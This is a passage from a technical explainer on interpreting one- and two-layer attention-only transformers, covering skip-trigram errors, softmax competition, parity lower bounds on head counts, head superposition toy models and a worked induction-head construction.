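where $f_1$ is the attention weight and $f_2$ the OV entry. No factor depends on $b$ and $c$ together. Elhage and colleagues point to a consequence. A head that raises both "keep ... in mind" and "keep ... at bay" also raises "keep ... in bay" and "keep ... at mind". To do the first two, it has to attend to "keep" from both "in" and "at", and the column for "keep" has to favour both "mind" and "bay". That is already enough to produce the other two.

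Suppose, for illustration, that when "keep" is not in the text, "in" is followed by "mind" 1 per cent of the time and by "bay" 0.1 per cent of the time, and that these figures are reversed after "at". When "keep" is present, the head puts nearly all its attention weight on "keep" and adds 4 to the logits of both "mind" and "bay". This multiplies their odds against all the other words by $e^4 \approx 54.6$.

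| Text | mind | bay | any other word |
|---|---|---|---|
| ... in | 1.0% | 0.1% | 98.9% |
| keep ... in | 34.3% | 3.4% | 62.2% |
| ... at | 0.1% | 1.0% | 98.9% |
| keep ... at | 3.4% | 34.3% | 62.2% |

When "keep" appears earlier in the text, the head makes "bay" 34 times more likely after "in", although "keep … in bay" is not an English phrase. Lowering the OV entry from "keep" to "bay" would weaken "keep … at bay" just as much, and reducing attention from "in" to "keep" would weaken "keep … in mind".

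The error adds little to the loss compared with how much the head reduces it. When "mind" follows "keep ... in", the head lowers the loss by 3.54 nats, and a head that raised only the right word would lower it by a further 0.034 nats. Elhage and colleagues likewise think the trade-off is probably worthwhile. They report seeing such errors often, but they didn't measure how much the errors add to the loss.

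### How far other parts of the model can repair it

The direct path has the dependence that the head lacks, because its entry $T_{cb}$ is specific to a pair of current and next tokens. In the table above, it already corrects most of the error. "In mind" is more common than "in bay" with or without "keep", so the right phrase stays ten times as likely as the wrong one.

Lowering the logit of "bay" after "in" further makes predictions worse in other texts, because the direct path applies to every "in". Suppose that one "in" in a hundred has an earlier "keep" that the head attends to, that "bay" never follows in those cases, and that the head stays fixed. The loss is lowest when the average predicted probability of "bay" after "in" equals its actual frequency, which the direct path achieves by lowering the logit of "bay" by only about 0.3. This reduces the probability of "bay" after "keep ...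 in" from 3.4 to 2.6 per cent, but in all other texts the model underestimates the probability of "bay" after "in" by about a quarter.

The direct path can do much more if the head cooperates. The product formula describes what "keep" adds, but "keep" also takes attention away from other tokens. Suppose the head attends to the current token whenever "keep" is absent, and give its OV table these columns:

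| Source token | Added to "mind" | Added to "bay" |
|---|---|---|
| keep | 4 | 4 |
| in | 0 | 4 |
| at | 4 | 0 |

Suppose the direct path lowers "bay" by 4 after "in" and "mind" by 4 after "at". Without "keep", the head attends to "in" itself and adds 4 to "bay", which cancels the direct path's reduction. With "keep", the attention moves away from "in" and the head adds 4 to both words. The direct path still lowers "bay" by 4, so only "mind" has a net increase. After "at", the same happens with the two words swapped. A single head makes no error as long as its attention is close to all-or-nothing.

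This construction does not show whether training produces such weights. Its entries linking "keep" to "in", "at", "mind" and "bay" are the same as in the faulty head, so an analyst looking only at those entries would report an error that the whole model does not make. The examples from Elhage and colleagues come from the expanded tables of individual heads, so they are better evidence about what the heads contribute than about what the models predict.

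Adding a head is a simpler repair. One head attends to "keep" only from "in" and raises "mind", while another attends to it only from "at" and raises "bay". Otherwise, each head can attend to a neutral token. If the other tokens are neutral, one head's effects for a fixed source word form a table of rank 1, with current tokens along one side and next tokens along the other. Twelve heads can produce a table of rank 12. This repair doesn't require a separate head for every phrase, because phrases interfere with each other only when they share a source word. The head that handles "keep ... in mind" can therefore serve other source words too.

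If a model distributes its skip-trigrams like this, a single head may be the wrong unit to read. Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues tested that possibility on an 18-layer model in *Progress on Attention*, which they ask readers to treat as preliminary. They trained a substitute for an attention layer out of many small features, each of which moved one piece of information using any mixture of the heads' attention patterns. When they restricted each feature to a single head, the substitute usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same accuracy, and many features became harder to interpret. They also found signs that where information moves is linked to what information moves, so that features covering both work better than features chosen without regard to attention. Their model is far larger than the one-layer models, but the results suggest caution about treating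 each head's two tables as a self-contained list.

### What it means to understand such a model

A one-layer model with 12 heads has 25 expanded tables, counting the direct path. Each has about 2.5 billion entries, for a total of more than 60 billion, all derived from about 80 million weights. Elhage and colleagues call the result a compressed Chinese room, after the philosopher John Searle's thought experiment in which a person answers questions in Chinese by following written rules without understanding the language. Path expansion lays out the rules but leaves the analyst with "a giant pile of cards" to go through.

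Sorting the entries by size works only partly, because scores in the QK table are not comparable between rows. Adding 10 to every score in the row for "in" changes no attention weight but moves that row's entries to the top of any list of large entries. Subtracting each row's average would remove the arbitrary constant, but a score of 4 above the average could still produce different attention weights in different rows, depending on how high the other tokens in the text score. Elhage and colleagues see no clearly right way to normalise the rows.

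Small entries can also mislead. An entry near zero might mean that the pattern is useless for prediction, or that another head attends to the same token and has the same effect. Similarly, in a regression with correlated inputs, one variable may get a coefficient near zero because another already carries the same information.

Elhage and colleagues say that whether they fully understand one-layer models depends on what "fully understand" means. They compare their understanding to that of someone who looks at the weights of a giant linear regression, or who knows what it means to query a large database. In their view, no mystery remains about the algorithm, and every parameter has a meaning in terms of tokens. But the model still contains far too much for anyone to hold in mind, and they had no satisfactory way to summarise it. They add that a single attention layer is "mostly" a generalised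 linear model, which passes a weighted sum of inputs through a fixed function. The match is only partial because the attention weights change with the text.

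## What one-layer models compute beyond skip-trigrams

Elhage and colleagues described one-layer attention-only models as an ensemble of bigrams and skip-trigrams whose tables can be read directly from the weights. In 2023 Buck Shlegeris, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, objected that this is false as a mathematical statement. He had first read it as saying that the attention layer is equivalent to a list of skip-trigrams, each of which adds a fixed amount to the logits whenever its tokens are present. For some one-layer models no such list exists, because a head that attends more to one token must attend less to the others. Elhage and colleagues mention this dependence in a footnote but don't return to it.

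### Competition for attention

In the earlier example, a head completes "R" to "Ralph". If we add a token to the text that has a score of 10 and an empty column in the OV table, the new token takes nearly all the attention. The weight on " Ralph" falls from 0.948 to 0.002, and the head adds 0.007 to "alph" instead of 2.84. The new token removes almost all of the head's effect on "alph", even though the entries for " Ralph" have not changed.

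Shlegeris suggests that a language model might use such a switch. Suppose a head raises the probability of nouns related to those in a news article. The same words can appear in Python source code, where these predictions would be wrong. If the head attends strongly to Python keywords and writes nothing from them, its skip-trigrams stop working in source code. Shlegeris doesn't claim to have found such a head, but he says the possibility shouldn't be ruled out without evidence.

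Copies of the same token also compete with each other for attention. Suppose $m$ copies of a token each have an exponentiated score of $r$, and the exponentiated scores of all other tokens sum to $R$. The copies get a total weight of $mr/(mr+R)$. With $r = 50$ and $R = 1$, one copy gets 0.980 and two get 0.990, so the head responds to whether the token is present. With $r = 1$ and $R = 100$, one copy gets 0.0099 and two get 0.0196, so the head responds to how often the token occurs. If each token made a fixed contribution, a second copy would always add as much as the first.

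### The four-string task

Shlegeris's counterexample is a language with only four strings, ACQT, ADQF, BCQF and BDQT. The model reads the first three letters and predicts the fourth, which is T if the first two are AC or BD and F otherwise. If the strings are equally common, knowing any single earlier letter leaves T and F equally likely. The current letter is always Q, so bigrams don't help either.

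Let $m(x,y)$ be the logit of T minus the logit of F after the letters $x$, $y$ and Q. A list of bigrams and skip-trigrams gives $m(x,y) = q + f(x) + g(y)$, with a constant for Q and one contribution from each earlier letter. For any choice of these numbers,

$$m(A,C) + m(B,D) = m(A,D) + m(B,C).$$

The task requires both terms on the left to be positive and both terms on the right to be negative, so no such list can do it. A list also can't do better than chance on average. Any gain on some strings is offset on others, and because the loss is a convex function of $m$, the lowest possible average loss is $\ln 2 \approx 0.693$ nats, the loss from always predicting 50 per cent.

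Two heads solve the task. The table gives their attention scores from Q and what each writes when it attends to a letter, where "T" means adding 5 to the logit of T. Shlegeris used scores of plus and minus 100,000, but 10 is enough.

| Letter attended to | Head 1 score | Head 1 writes | Head 2 score | Head 2 writes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −10 | nothing | 10 | nothing |
| B | 10 | nothing | −10 | nothing |
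| C | 0 | T | 0 | F |
| D | 0 | F | 0 | T |
| Q | −10 | nothing | −10 | nothing |

When B is present, head 1 attends to it and has no effect. If the text starts with A, C or D has the highest remaining score, so head 1 attends to it and writes the answer that is correct after A. Head 2 does the same for texts that start with B.

| Text | Head 1 attends to | Head 1 writes | Head 2 attends to | Head 2 writes | Prediction |
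|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACQ | C | T | A | nothing | T |
| ADQ | D | F | A | nothing | F |
| BCQ | B | nothing | C | F | F |
| BDQ | B | nothing | D | T | T |

In each case the model gives the right letter a probability of about 99.3 per cent, and larger OV entries would bring it closer to 100. Shlegeris thinks gradient descent would probably find such weights fairly easily, though he reports no training run.

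### Olah's reply

Chris Olah, a co-author of the framework that Shlegeris was criticising, replied that he understands this behaviour as competition between skip-trigrams. He defines a skip-trigram as a pair of entries, one in the QK table and one in the OV table. A skip-trigram with a higher QK score can crowd out one with a lower score. He compares this to protein binding, where a protein with a high binding affinity can block another from binding, but it is still correct to say that both have binding affinities.

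Olah also addressed the phrase "independent skip-trigram models", which may have caused some of the confusion. "Independent" was meant to describe the heads, each of which is a separate model whose output the layer adds to the others, and not the skip-trigrams within a head. He knew that skip-trigrams competed for attention, but conceded that he hadn't realised this competition could produce behaviour like that in the four-string task.

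The two men agree about how the model works and disagree about what counts as a skip-trigram. Olah is right that the tables leave nothing out. Anyone with the two tables above and the softmax rule can work out every prediction. Shlegeris is right that the entries cannot be read one pair at a time. Head 1 contains the pair "C ... Q T" and head 2 contains "C ... Q F", with equal scores and equal outputs, so an analyst who added them up would conclude that C has no effect. The letters A and B have no outputs at all, yet they determine which of the two heads acts. (Shlegeris also drew a conclusion about reading weights without the data distribution, which raises questions beyond expressivity.)

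Shlegeris mentions that participants in a Redwood research programme informally investigated whether trained models behave much like additive lists. They found the additive description somewhat accurate but not excellent, though he gives no figures.

### What one head can rank first

A single head is already non-additive. Head 1 alone makes $m(A,C)$ about 5, $m(A,D)$ about −5 and the other two about 0, which no list of fixed contributions could do. But one head is still much closer to an additive list than this suggests. With one head and current token $b$, the logit of $c$ is $T_{cb} + N_c/D$, where $D = \sum_j e^{S_{b a_j}}$ is the softmax denominator. Multiplying by $D$ gives

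$$D\,\ell(c) = \sum_j e^{S_{b a_j}}\,\big(T_{cb} + O_{c a_j}\big).$$

The right side has one term per source token, and each term depends only on that token, the current token and the next one. Since $D$ is positive and the same for every $c$, dividing by it changes the probabilities but not their order. So every one-headed model ranks the possible next tokens in the same order as some additive list of skip-trigrams (if the scores depend on position, the list's entries must too). In that list, a token that switches the head off adds a large multiple of the direct path's logits, which outweighs all the other terms.

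With two heads, the same step multiplies by two denominators, so the terms can involve two source tokens at once. Rajaraman and colleagues generalize this to $k$ heads for yes-or-no tasks on a string of bits with a fixed current token. They prove that the model's decision is the sign of a polynomial whose terms each involve at most $k$ of the bits. The number of heads therefore limits how many earlier tokens can jointly determine which answer the model ranks first.

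### Why k heads cannot compute the parity of k+1 bits

The four-string task is equivalent to two-bit parity. If A and C stand for 0, and B and D for 1, the answer is F when the number of ones is odd and T when it is even. Parity is the hardest case for a model limited in this way because flipping any one bit always reverses the answer. Rajaraman and colleagues proved that $k$ heads can compute the parity of $k$ bits but not of $k+1$, so Shlegeris's two heads are the fewest that can do the task.

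The model reads the bits $x_1, \dots, x_n$ followed by a fixed query token. Each bit value at each position can have any embedding, in any number of dimensions and with unlimited precision. The model "computes" a function if it gives the right answer the higher logit on every input, with ties counting as 0, so the probabilities need not be near 1. The model has no direct path, but adding one would not change what it can compute, because with a fixed current token the direct path only adds a constant, which a head can supply instead.

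Let $\Delta(x)$ be the logit of 0 minus the logit of 1. Each head contributes a fraction, so

$$\Delta(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{k} \frac{s_j(x)}{d_j(x)} .$$

The denominator $d_j$ is the softmax sum of head $j$. Both $s_j$ and $d_j$ are sums with one term per position, and each term depends on at most one bit. The earlier argument for one head and two bits extends in three steps.

Clearing the denominators comes first. Since every $d_j$ is positive, multiplying $\Delta$ by all of them keeps its sign and gives

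$$F(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{k} s_j(x) \prod_{i \neq j} d_i(x).$$

Expanding the products turns $F$ into a sum of terms with $k$ factors each. Each factor depends on at most one of the $k+1$ input bits, so each term depends on at most $k$ of them and is independent of at least one.

If we add the values of $F$ at inputs with an even number of ones and subtract its values at inputs with an odd number, the total over all $2^{k+1}$ inputs is zero. This is because each term of $F$ doesn't depend on at least one of the bits. If that bit is $x_3$, for example, we can pair the inputs that differ only in $x_3$. The term has the same value on both inputs in a pair, but they have opposite parity, so their contributions cancel. The same argument applies to every other term, using a bit that the term doesn't depend on.

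A model that computed parity would need $F \ge 0$ on every even input and $F < 0$ on every odd one. In the signed sum, every contribution would then be at least zero, and those from the $2^k$ odd inputs would be positive. The sum would therefore be positive, but it is zero for any weights, so no such model exists.

The proof holds for any embedding size and arithmetic precision, so increasing either can't make up for a missing head. It assumes that the heads' outputs go directly to the logits. An MLP after the attention layer could combine them in ways that don't reduce to this sum.

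### A construction with k heads

Meeting the bound takes a different trick from the hard switches in Shlegeris's solution. Let $c$ be the number of ones among $k$ bits. Rajaraman and colleagues give every 0 an exponentiated score of $j/k$ in head $j$, and every 1 a score of $1 + j/k$. The query token gets almost no attention. The denominator of head $j$ is then

$$(k-c)\,\frac{j}{k} + c\left(1 + \frac{j}{k}\right) = c + j .$$

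The value matrices can make the numerator any expression $\alpha_j + \beta_j c$. Adding up the heads gives a sum of simple fractions in $c$, and by choosing the coefficients one can make it equal

$$\Delta(c) = (-1)^k\,\frac{(c - \tfrac12)(c - \tfrac32)\cdots(c - k + \tfrac12)}{(c+1)(c+2)\cdots(c+k)} .$$

The denominator is always positive. The numerator crosses zero halfway between consecutive whole numbers from 0 to $k$, so $\Delta$ is positive at $c = 0$, negative at $c = 1$, positive at $c = 2$ and so on, as parity requires.

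For two bits, the heads contribute

$$\Delta(c) = \frac{4.25 + 0.5c}{c+1} + \frac{-7.75 + 0.5c}{c+2},$$

which is 0.375 with no ones, −0.042 with one and 0.0625 with two. Scaling up the values makes these gaps as wide as one likes.

Scaling doesn't remove the need for precision, though. With ten bits and seven ones, individual heads make contributions larger than 700,000 in magnitude, which must cancel to leave about 0.00000003. 32-bit arithmetic isn't precise enough for that. Other weights might need less precision, but the general guarantee is weak. Rajaraman and colleagues prove that some finite precision is enough for any function that $k$ heads can compute, but their bound on the number of bits is exponential in the number of heads times the input length. The expressivity result is exact, but it gives little reason to expect a trained model with ten heads to learn ten-bit parity.

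### Earlier results on parity

This is the last of several results in quick succession. A two-layer construction for parity already existed, but in January 2025 *A completely uniform transformer for parity* still listed as open whether one layer with a constant embedding dimension could recognise parity on inputs of every length. It noted that the known lower-bound methods didn't seem to apply.

*Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers*, by Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga, settles the question by proving that a fixed one-layer transformer cannot compute parity on long enough inputs. The proof uses sensitivity averaged over all inputs, which for parity is $n$, the maximum. For a fixed one-layer transformer, this average grows more slowly, roughly like $\sqrt{n}$. Unlike the head-count theorem, the result covers layers followed by an MLP of fixed size.

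In *Lower bounds for one-layer transformers that compute parity* (2026), Daniel Hsu then gave a lower bound on the number of heads. Hsu lets a rational function (a ratio of polynomials) process the output of the attention layer, and shows that the number of heads times the function's degree must grow at least in proportion to $n$. Rajaraman and colleagues quote the bound as $n/4$. The degree is 1 when the logits are computed directly from the heads, so Hsu's bound shows that 20 heads fail on more than 80 bits. The exact result shows that they fail on 21.

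Hsu also points out that one head is enough for parity if the network after the attention layer can grow with the input. The head averages the bits, which gives the fraction that are ones, and a large enough network can use that fraction to compute whether the number of ones is odd or even. The number of heads is therefore the limiting factor only in models without MLPs, or with MLPs too small for this computation.

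### How many heads other tasks need

In a task closely related to Shlegeris's, the model has to select one of two words. The input is a bit followed by two different words and a query, and the answer is the first word if the bit is 0 and the second if it is 1. If there are only two possible words, their order acts as a second bit and the answer depends on the parity of the two bits, so one head can't do the task, however wide it is. If the parity of $k$ selector bits decides between the words, the task takes exactly $k+1$ heads. The same $k+1$ heads can work for a vocabulary of any finite size, because they can copy whichever words appear in the input.

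Following a chain of lookups is also hard for a single layer. In two-hop lookup, the model finds an earlier occurrence of the current token, takes the token after it, then looks for an earlier occurrence of that token and outputs its successor. Consider the text

$$a \;\; x_0 \;\; b \;\; (1-x_0) \;\; ? \;\; y \;\; ?$$

where $y$ is $a$ if a second bit $x_1$ is 0, and $b$ if it is 1. The final "?" leads to $y$. From there, $a$ leads to $x_0$ and $b$ leads to its opposite. The output is the parity of $x_0$ and $x_1$, and every position depends on at most one of them, so the cancellation argument applies and a single head fails. Rajaraman and colleagues extend the encoding to show that $k+1$ hops need at least $k+1$ heads. They leave open how close this is to the truth, because the known one-layer constructions use a number of heads exponential in the number of hops. For one hop, which is ordinary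 induction, the bound demands only a single head, so the difficulty there has to come from the limit on total size that Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky proved.

One attention layer with $2^n$ heads can compute any yes-or-no function of $n$ bits by using the competition between tokens in the softmax. Any such function is a weighted sum of products of bits. For two-bit parity, the sum is $x_1 + x_2 - 2x_1x_2$. A product such as $x_1x_2$ equals 1 only if all its bits are 1, and one head can detect this. The head gives the query token a middling score, and gives each bit in the product a higher score if it is 0 and a lower one if it is 1. The head therefore attends to the query token only when every bit in the product is 1. Only the query token has a nonzero value, so the head's output indicates whether the product is 1. The layer then adds the heads' outputs, weighted by the coefficients in the sum.

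This construction needs up to one head for every product, which can be far more than necessary. The sum for parity contains every possible product of the bits, so at 20 bits the construction uses about a million heads when 20 would be enough. But most functions can't be computed with so few heads. Polynomials of low degree in few variables can produce only a limited number of sign patterns, and by counting them Rajaraman and colleagues find that $k$ heads can compute at most $2^{O(kn^2)}$ different functions. There are $2^{2^n}$ functions of $n$ bits, so almost all of them need on the order of $2^n/n^2$ heads or more.

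### Attention head superposition

Lower bounds of this kind also bear on a dispute about how computation is divided among trained attention heads. Superposition is a neural network's ability to represent more features than it has neurons, with some interference between the features. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023*, Jermyn, Olah and Henighan proposed that something similar happens with attention heads, so that a layer can represent more skip-trigrams than its heads can keep separate.

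They trained small one-layer transformers on random tokens in which certain skip-trigrams were more common than chance. These skip-trigrams all started with the same token, but the next token depended on the current one, as in "0 ... 1 4" and "0 ... 2 5". They call such sets OV-incoherent. A head that attends to 0 from both 1 and 2 raises the logits of both 4 and 5 in each case, which is the same error as "keep ... in bay". When there were more incompatible skip-trigrams than heads, each skip-trigram was spread over at least two heads. They concluded that studying a head in isolation can be misleading.

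Two months later, Conerly, Jermyn and Olah reported in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — July 2023* that two heads can handle a large number of these skip-trigrams with zero loss. The first head always attends to the current token and raises the continuation that is correct if 0 has occurred. The second head attends to 0 if it is present and writes nothing. Otherwise, it attends to the current token and lowers the same continuation by the same amount.

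| Earlier 0? | Current token | First head | Second head | Total effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | 1 | raises 4 | nothing | raises 4 |
| yes | 2 | raises 5 | nothing | raises 5 |
| no | 1 | raises 4 | lowers 4 | none |
| no | 2 | raises 5 | lowers 5 | none |

After finding this, they no longer felt certain that "superposition" was the best description. A commenter on a later toy model was blunter, writing that a copying head and a negative copying head solve the task perfectly, and that the original researchers had suspected superposition only because they hadn't yet understood the algorithm. ("Copying" is loose here, because the heads write the continuation and not the token they attend to.)

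One head may be enough. The direct path can replace the first head if training can adjust it freely, as in the repair of "keep ... in bay". The toy models had trivial embeddings and unembeddings, which probably prevented this.

The trained models divided the work less neatly than the table does. Anthropic reports that each head handled a subset of the skip-trigrams. The warning about studying heads in isolation therefore still applies, even if the label doesn't. Heads that subtract also occur outside toy models. *Copy Suppression* (2023) studies "negative heads" in a GPT language model, including heads that earlier researchers had named "anti-induction heads".

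A second toy task was meant to produce superposition in a different way. The current token is always 0, and two of the tokens 1 to 4, possibly the same one twice, appear among irrelevant numbers earlier in the text. The model must identify which of the ten unordered pairs appeared, and a one-layer model with two heads learned to do this perfectly. The task is "OV-coherent" because the current token never changes, but the correct output for a head that finds a 3, for example, depends on the other token in the pair.

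In the trained model, one head attended to 2 if it was present, otherwise to 3, then 4, then 1. The other head used the reverse order (1, 4, 3, 2). If the first head attends to 3, there is no 2 in the text, so it can raise only the pairs (1,3), (3,3) and (3,4), and not (2,3). If the tokens are 3 and 4, the second head attends to 4, which means there is no 1, and it raises (2,4), (3,4) and (4,4). Both heads therefore raise the correct pair, (3,4), and only one head raises each of the others.

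The scheme is a good example of a head using softmax competition to respond to tokens it isn't attending to, but the task doesn't need it. A single head can attend equally to the two relevant tokens and let each raise the score of every pair that contains it, by 3 for its own double and by 2 for the others. If the text contains 3 and 4, the pair (3,4) gets 4 points, each double gets 3, and any other pair gets 2 or 0. If it contains 3 twice, (3,3) gets 6 and the next-highest pairs get 4. The head averages these figures, which halves them all but keeps their order. The right pair always scores highest, so an additive list of skip-trigrams is enough for the task.

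That solution needs a head with at least four dimensions, because its table has rank 4. One of the researchers behind the task agreed and said they had found the single-head solution on paper before training. They added that two heads of one dimension each could still learn the task, and that the preference orders matter in that case. So sharing may be useful because each head's rank is limited, rather than because of the number of pairs.

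Both toy tasks started from a count of skip-trigrams, on the unproven assumption that the model had too few heads. Showing that a model holds more circuits than its heads can separate requires first showing that the task needs more heads than the model has. Head-count theorems can show this for exact computation, but neither task came with one. A later toy model in the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's interpretability publication, avoids the problem by building in the shortage. It generates data from five artificial heads, each with sparse attention patterns and a sparse OV table, and trains a model with fewer heads to imitate them. The geometry of the results strongly resembled superposition in neurons. This is better evidence that heads can share circuits in this way, but because the shortage was built in, it doesn't show whether language models also have more circuits than their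 heads can separate.

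## Two-layer models and the induction head

A second attention layer reads a residual stream that already contains the first layer's output. The second layer adds something new only if its heads use that output, which Elhage and colleagues call composing with the first-layer heads.

Let $g$ be a first-layer head and $h$ a second-layer head. Everything $g$ adds to the stream passes through $W_{OV}^g$, and $h$ reads the stream through $W_Q^h$, $W_K^h$ and $W_V^h$. If all three give zero when multiplied by $W_{OV}^g$, for every $g$, then $h$ depends only on the token embeddings and would produce the same output in the first layer. A model with 12 such heads in each layer is therefore equivalent to a one-layer model with 24 heads, and has the same limits. For example, it can't compute the parity of 25 bits, by the theorem of Rajaraman and colleagues.

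Many heads in trained models may do little composition. In the two-layer model that Elhage and colleagues analyzed, most heads didn't seem to be involved in substantial composition, although a later correction found more of it than they had first reported. They speculate that in a small model, a few more skip-trigram heads are a competitive use of the second layer.

### Three kinds of composition

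A head uses its input in three places, so there are three ways for it to use what an earlier head wrote.

| Kind | Product that must not be zero | What the earlier head changes |
|---|---|---|
| Q-composition | $W_Q^h W_{OV}^g$ | the query at the current position |
| K-composition | $W_K^h W_{OV}^g$ | the keys at the source positions |
| V-composition | $W_V^h W_{OV}^g$ | the information that $h$ carries away from a source |

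V-composition is the least novel of the three. If $g$ moves information from one position to another and $h$ moves it on to a third, the pair acts like one additional head. Q- and K-composition change where $h$ attends and can't be reduced to an additional head in this way.

Path expansion shows where each kind enters. With $X = W_E\,t$ as before, the stream after the first layer is $X' = X + \sum_g W_{OV}^g X (A^g)^\top$. Putting $X'$ through the second layer and the unembedding gives

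$$
\begin{aligned}
L = {}& W_U W_E\,t + \sum_{g} W_U W_{OV}^g W_E\,t\,(A^g)^\top + \sum_{h} W_U W_{OV}^h W_E\,t\,(A^h)^\top \\
&+ \sum_{h}\sum_{g} W_U W_{OV}^h W_{OV}^g W_E\,t\,(A^h A^g)^\top .
\end{aligned}
$$

With 12 heads per layer, a two-layer model has one direct path, 24 single-head terms and 144 terms that pass through a head in each layer. Only the 144 terms, which come from V-composition, have a form that a one-layer model lacks.

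The larger change is hidden inside $A^h$. A second-layer head computes its scores from $X'$ instead of $X$. Writing $B^g$ for $W_{OV}^g W_E$, the scores expand to

$$
\begin{aligned}
X'^\top W_{QK}^h X' = {}& t^\top W_E^\top W_{QK}^h W_E\, t \\
&+ \sum_g A^g\, t^\top (B^g)^\top W_{QK}^h W_E\, t \\
&+ \sum_g t^\top W_E^\top W_{QK}^h B^g\, t\,(A^g)^\top \\
&+ \sum_{g,g'} A^g\, t^\top (B^g)^\top W_{QK}^h B^{g'} t\,(A^{g'})^\top .
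\end{aligned}
$$

Every line has the form $A_q\, t^\top W\, t\, A_k^\top$, which Elhage and colleagues write as $A_q \otimes A_k \otimes W$. The matrix $A_q$ describes how the first layer moved tokens to the current position, $A_k$ describes how it moved them to the source position, and $W$ is a vocabulary-by-vocabulary table that compares the two. If $A_q$ or $A_k$ is the identity matrix, Id, nothing moved on that side.

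| Form | Terms per head | What the table compares |
|---|---|---|
| $\mathrm{Id} \otimes \mathrm{Id} \otimes W$ | 1 | the current token with the source token |
| $A^g \otimes \mathrm{Id} \otimes W$ (Q-composition) | 12 | tokens moved to the current position with the source token |
| $\mathrm{Id} \otimes A^g \otimes W$ (K-composition) | 12 | the current token with tokens moved to the source position |
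| $A^g \otimes A^{g'} \otimes W$ (both) | 144 | tokens moved to the current position with tokens moved to the source position |

A one-layer model has only the top row. Its attention score for a source token depends only on that token, the current token and their positions, so changing the token before the source can't change the score. Induction heads need the score to depend on that preceding token, which is possible in a two-layer model.

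### Building an induction head

Elhage and colleagues call the minimal version K-composition with a previous-token head. A first-layer head $g$ attends to the previous position and copies its token forward, so every position holds its own token and the one before it. A second-layer head $h$ compares the current token with the preceding tokens stored at earlier positions. A match means the current token has occurred before, and the matching position holds the token that followed it. The second-layer head attends to that position and copies that token.

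In the expansion, this is the term $\mathrm{Id} \otimes A^{\text{prev}} \otimes W$, where $A^{\text{prev}}$ is the attention pattern of the previous-token head. If $a_j$ is the token at position $j$ and that head attends exactly one step back, the term adds

$$W_{a_i\, a_{j-1}}, \qquad W = W_E^\top W_{QK}^h W_{OV}^g W_E ,$$

to the score from position $i$ to position $j$. For induction, the diagonal of $W$ has to be large and everything else small, so that a token matches itself and nothing else. The head's OV table, $W_U W_{OV}^h W_E$, needs a strong diagonal too, so that the attended token raises its own logit. Because of the rank limit, tokens with similar vectors also match partially, which may help to explain why these heads repeat sequences approximately as well as exactly.

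Take a vocabulary of three made-up words, "dax", "wug" and "fep", and a text that consists of a start marker followed by

> fep dax wug fep dax

The earlier "dax" was followed by "wug", so induction should predict "wug". In this example, the residual stream has nine dimensions, split into three blocks of three. The first block holds the current token, with (1,0,0) for "dax", (0,1,0) for "wug" and (0,0,1) for "fep". The second holds the previous token. The unembedding reads the logits of the three words, in the same order, from the third. Initially, only the first block is nonzero, and the start marker is zero in all three blocks.

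The previous-token head copies the token block from one position back into the predecessor block. The second-layer head scores each source position at 10 times the dot product of the current token block and the source's predecessor block. From the final "dax", this gives:

| Position | Token | Token block | Predecessor block | Score | Attention weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | start marker | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0.00005 |
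| 1 | fep | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0.00005 |
| 2 | dax | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 1 | 0 | 0.00005 |
| 3 | wug | 0, 1, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 10 | 0.99977 |
| 4 | fep | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 0 | 0 | 0.00005 |
| 5 | dax | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 1 | 0 | 0.00005 |

The earlier "dax" gets a score of 0, because the word before it was "fep". Nearly all the attention goes to the position after it. The head then multiplies the token block at that position by 5 and writes the result to the output block, which raises the logit of "wug" by 5.00 and every other logit by less than 0.001. The model gives "wug" a probability of 98.7 per cent.

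Without the start marker, the first word could attend only to itself and would record itself as its own predecessor, creating a false match later. Trained induction heads also attend to the marker when they find no match, and then have no effect. The head above doesn't do this. At the first "wug" every score is 0, so it spreads its attention evenly and slightly raises the logit of each word seen so far. An extra dimension that gives the marker a score of 5 would fix this, because 5 is enough to outweigh a few words that score 0 but takes less than 1 per cent of the attention from a match that scores 10.

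### What a one-layer copying head predicts

Copying heads in one-layer models also raise the logits of tokens that have already occurred, but their attention depends on learned statistics about which tokens tend to follow which. Made-up words have no such statistics, so suppose the copying head gives all six positions a score of 0 and has the same OV table as the induction head. Each position then gets a sixth of the attention.

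| Next word | Logit from copying head | Probability | Logit from induction head | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dax | 1.67 | 41.1% | 0.00 | 0.7% |
| fep | 1.67 | 41.1% | 0.00 | 0.7% |
| wug | 0.83 | 17.9% | 5.00 | 98.7% |

The copying head in effect counts words, so it gives the right answer, "wug", the lowest of the three probabilities because "wug" has occurred only once. The order of the earlier words doesn't affect its output, so it gives the same three probabilities after "dax fep wug fep dax", while the induction head now predicts "fep".

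Ordinary text has similar cases, such as the opening paragraph of the first Harry Potter book, where the tokenizer always splits "Dursley" into tokens starting with "D" and "urs". At a later "D", an induction head in the two-layer model attends to the earlier "urs" and raises the logit for "urs". A one-layer head can complete "R" to "Ralph" only because the whole name occurs earlier as a single token.

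*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) uses this difference to define an induction head as one that completes repeated sequences of random tokens in this way. A copying head that attends to plausible continuations can look like an induction head on English text, but random tokens offer no plausible continuations to attend to. The definition is based only on behaviour, so it also covers heads that get the same result by a different mechanism.

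If "dax" has already occurred three times, followed twice by "wug" and once by "fep", all three matches score 10 and share the attention equally. The logits are about 3.33 for "wug" and 1.67 for "fep", which makes "wug" about five times as likely, although it followed "dax" only twice as often. Sanford and colleagues define the induction task by the latest earlier occurrence, so solving their version would also require a preference for later positions. The blog post *'Recency bias' in an induction head* reports a slight preference for later positions in a trained two-layer attention-only model. This preference apparently doesn't come from the positional embeddings or from any particular first-layer head.

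### One head per layer is enough

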